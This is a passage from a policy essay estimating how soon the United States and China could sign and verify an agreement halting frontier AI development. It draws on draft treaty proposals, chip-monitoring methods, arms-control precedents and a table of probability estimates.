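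The draft would go further than the agreement Guest had in mind by also banning research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. Without such a ban, better algorithms would let developers build more dangerous models within the same limit. Scher and colleagues would enforce the ban through methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. The ban looks like the weakest part of the scheme, because the Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme for years, and research on algorithms would probably be easier to hide since it needs less physical space.

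They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, both countries would lose useful AI systems, and inspections might expose secrets. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

A milder proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would require audits of models, security and company governance once computing passed a set amount. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Governments would give up less when they signed, but they would be agreeing to accept outsiders' future decisions without knowing what those would be. A state that distrusts its rival may find that harder to accept than a fixed limit.

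### How ready the checks are

Counting chips is the most practical part of verification. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the supply chain that makes them is concentrated, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Chips already in use are harder to find, so Scher and colleagues would combine company reports, intelligence, electricity measurements and surprise inspections.

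Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were being used for. The draft allows running existing models but not training large new ones, and the same chips can do both. It envisages tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could detect the difference, but members would still have to develop them. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines, which might hold a company's most valuable secrets or be used for military work. Trump spoke against that kind of openness in September, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News.

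Waiting may make verification harder. The superpowers could agree on missile limits in 1972 partly because their satellites had improved since the 1960s. With AI, however, chips may spread to more owners and more countries may learn to make them, while improved algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues warn that some such developments would make reliable monitoring impossible. Better sensors and on-chip mechanisms would make verification easier, but nobody knows which changes will come faster.

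Inspection rules for past treaties took at least about a year to write. Rules for an AI agreement would probably take longer unless engineers have the chip mechanisms working before the talks begin.

### The calendar from September 2026

The table shows the chance of a signed agreement if the clock did start in September 2026. Both probability columns use Guest's 40 percent chance of serious negotiations. The middle column uses his curve, with a median of four years for talks that succeed, and the last column uses the wider curve, with a median of two years.

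| Signed by | Four-year median | Two-year median |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Near 0% | 6% |
| September 2028 | 2% | 20% |
| September 2029 | 10% | 29% |
| September 2030 | 20% | 34% |
| September 2032 | 33% | 38% |
| September 2034 | 38% | 39% |

The 40 percent figure applies if both countries are alarmed and campaigners push hard, which Guest guessed would take 20 to 30 people. He thought alarm in one country might be enough, because its government could offer the other something in return for agreeing. But he thought no amount of work could produce an agreement of this kind before at least one of them was alarmed.

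These figures assume that September 2026 met the conditions, so they are too high for anyone who doubts that it did. If there is one chance in four that it did, the chance of signature by September 2030 falls from 20 to 5 percent on the slower curve and from 34 to about 8 percent on the faster one, plus whatever a later alarm would add. If that alarm came in September 2027, every date in the table would be a year later.

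The benefits might come soon after signing. Guest estimated about a 70 percent chance that the agreement would be fully in force, or that governments would mostly be following it anyway, within six months of signing. On his curve, that implies at least a 14 percent chance of a working agreement by March 2031. The main risk he saw was that governments would be too suspicious to act without verification and would have to wait for a complicated system.

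Whether any of these dates is early enough depends on how fast AI advances. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They fear such systems could produce far more capable ones within months or a few years, and want the halt to come before that point.

If governments have until September 2028, the length of negotiations matters a great deal, because the chance of an agreement is ten times as high on the faster curve as on the slower one. If they have until September 2032, the two curves give nearly the same chance, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether governments want an agreement at all. These forecasts are medians, so even the expert who said 2028 thinks there is a 50 percent chance that automation comes later.

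In 2023 the Bristol forecaster estimated at least a 40 percent chance that governments could put the agreement into practice before it stopped being useful. The estimate doesn't independently support Guest's four-year figure, because the forecaster adopted that figure after initially expecting talks to take only one or two years. It also relied on a review of forecasts whose median date for AI that transforms the world economy was 2045. If such AI arrived in 2028 instead, governments would have very little time after an alarm in 2026.

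The Bristol estimate of 40 percent is the chance that there would be enough time, while Guest's 40 percent is the chance that the two governments would negotiate seriously. If these events were independent, the chance of both would be 16 percent.

### Ways to save time

A treaty text written before the political trigger can save months, as the accident conventions showed. Scher and colleagues wrote a draft agreement, with a plan for introducing it in stages, so that leaders would have something to adopt once they want one. Such a private draft can identify the questions a treaty must settle, but it contains no concessions from either government. The Western test-ban draft of 1962, by contrast, came from governments that had spent four years learning what the Soviet Union would refuse. The thresholds in the Scher draft will also need regular revision, because a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations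 in 2030 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same number in 2025.

The IAEA's guidelines of 1984 and 1985 may be a better precedent, since experts from many governments had already agreed on their wording. If American and Chinese officials used their dialogue to write even a non-binding guide to evaluating models before release, treaty negotiators could later borrow from it.

Guest was most enthusiastic about developing and testing ways to monitor the use of computing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that rivals have done this sort of work together before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Within two years their governments had agreed on new verification rules for a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests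 but had never entered into force. A similar AI experiment could start with ordinary chips in a neutral data centre and no secret models. Officials may still object that experts who learn how monitoring works also learn how to evade it. Trump's remark about not opening up also suggests that even a harmless experiment would need top-level approval.

An informal first step is already under way. It gives officials on both sides practice in dealing with each other, but it could also absorb their attention. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. If Washington and Beijing hold regular meetings and exchange occasional incident reports, their leaders may feel they have dealt with the problem, much as the 1963 treaty made nuclear testing less visible without stopping it. Setting a date by which the dialogue must produce something specific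 would be one safeguard, though negotiators often miss deadlines they set for themselves.

Goldstein and Salib make the most forceful proposal. They argue that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should offer a mutual slowdown and be prepared to threaten China's trade to get it. Their premise about China seems right. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, which is the bargain Goldstein and Salib expect Beijing to refuse. Trade measures also helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol.

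Those measures gave countries a reason to join a treaty that its sponsors had already accepted. The United States has not accepted a slowdown, so for now it would be threatening China over a limit that it rejects itself. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it responded to American tariffs by cutting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Withholding chips would put less pressure on China than it once would have, because China has ordered few of the H200 chips that American rules still let it buy and is developing its own. Trump has acknowledged that China will make chips if the United States stops selling them.

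A threat could also backfire by convincing Beijing that the slowdown is meant to keep China behind. A government that signs with that suspicion has a reason to cheat, so its rival has reason to demand more inspections, which take longer to negotiate. The threat would be more credible and less alarming if Washington first publicly stated the limits it would accept on its own companies.
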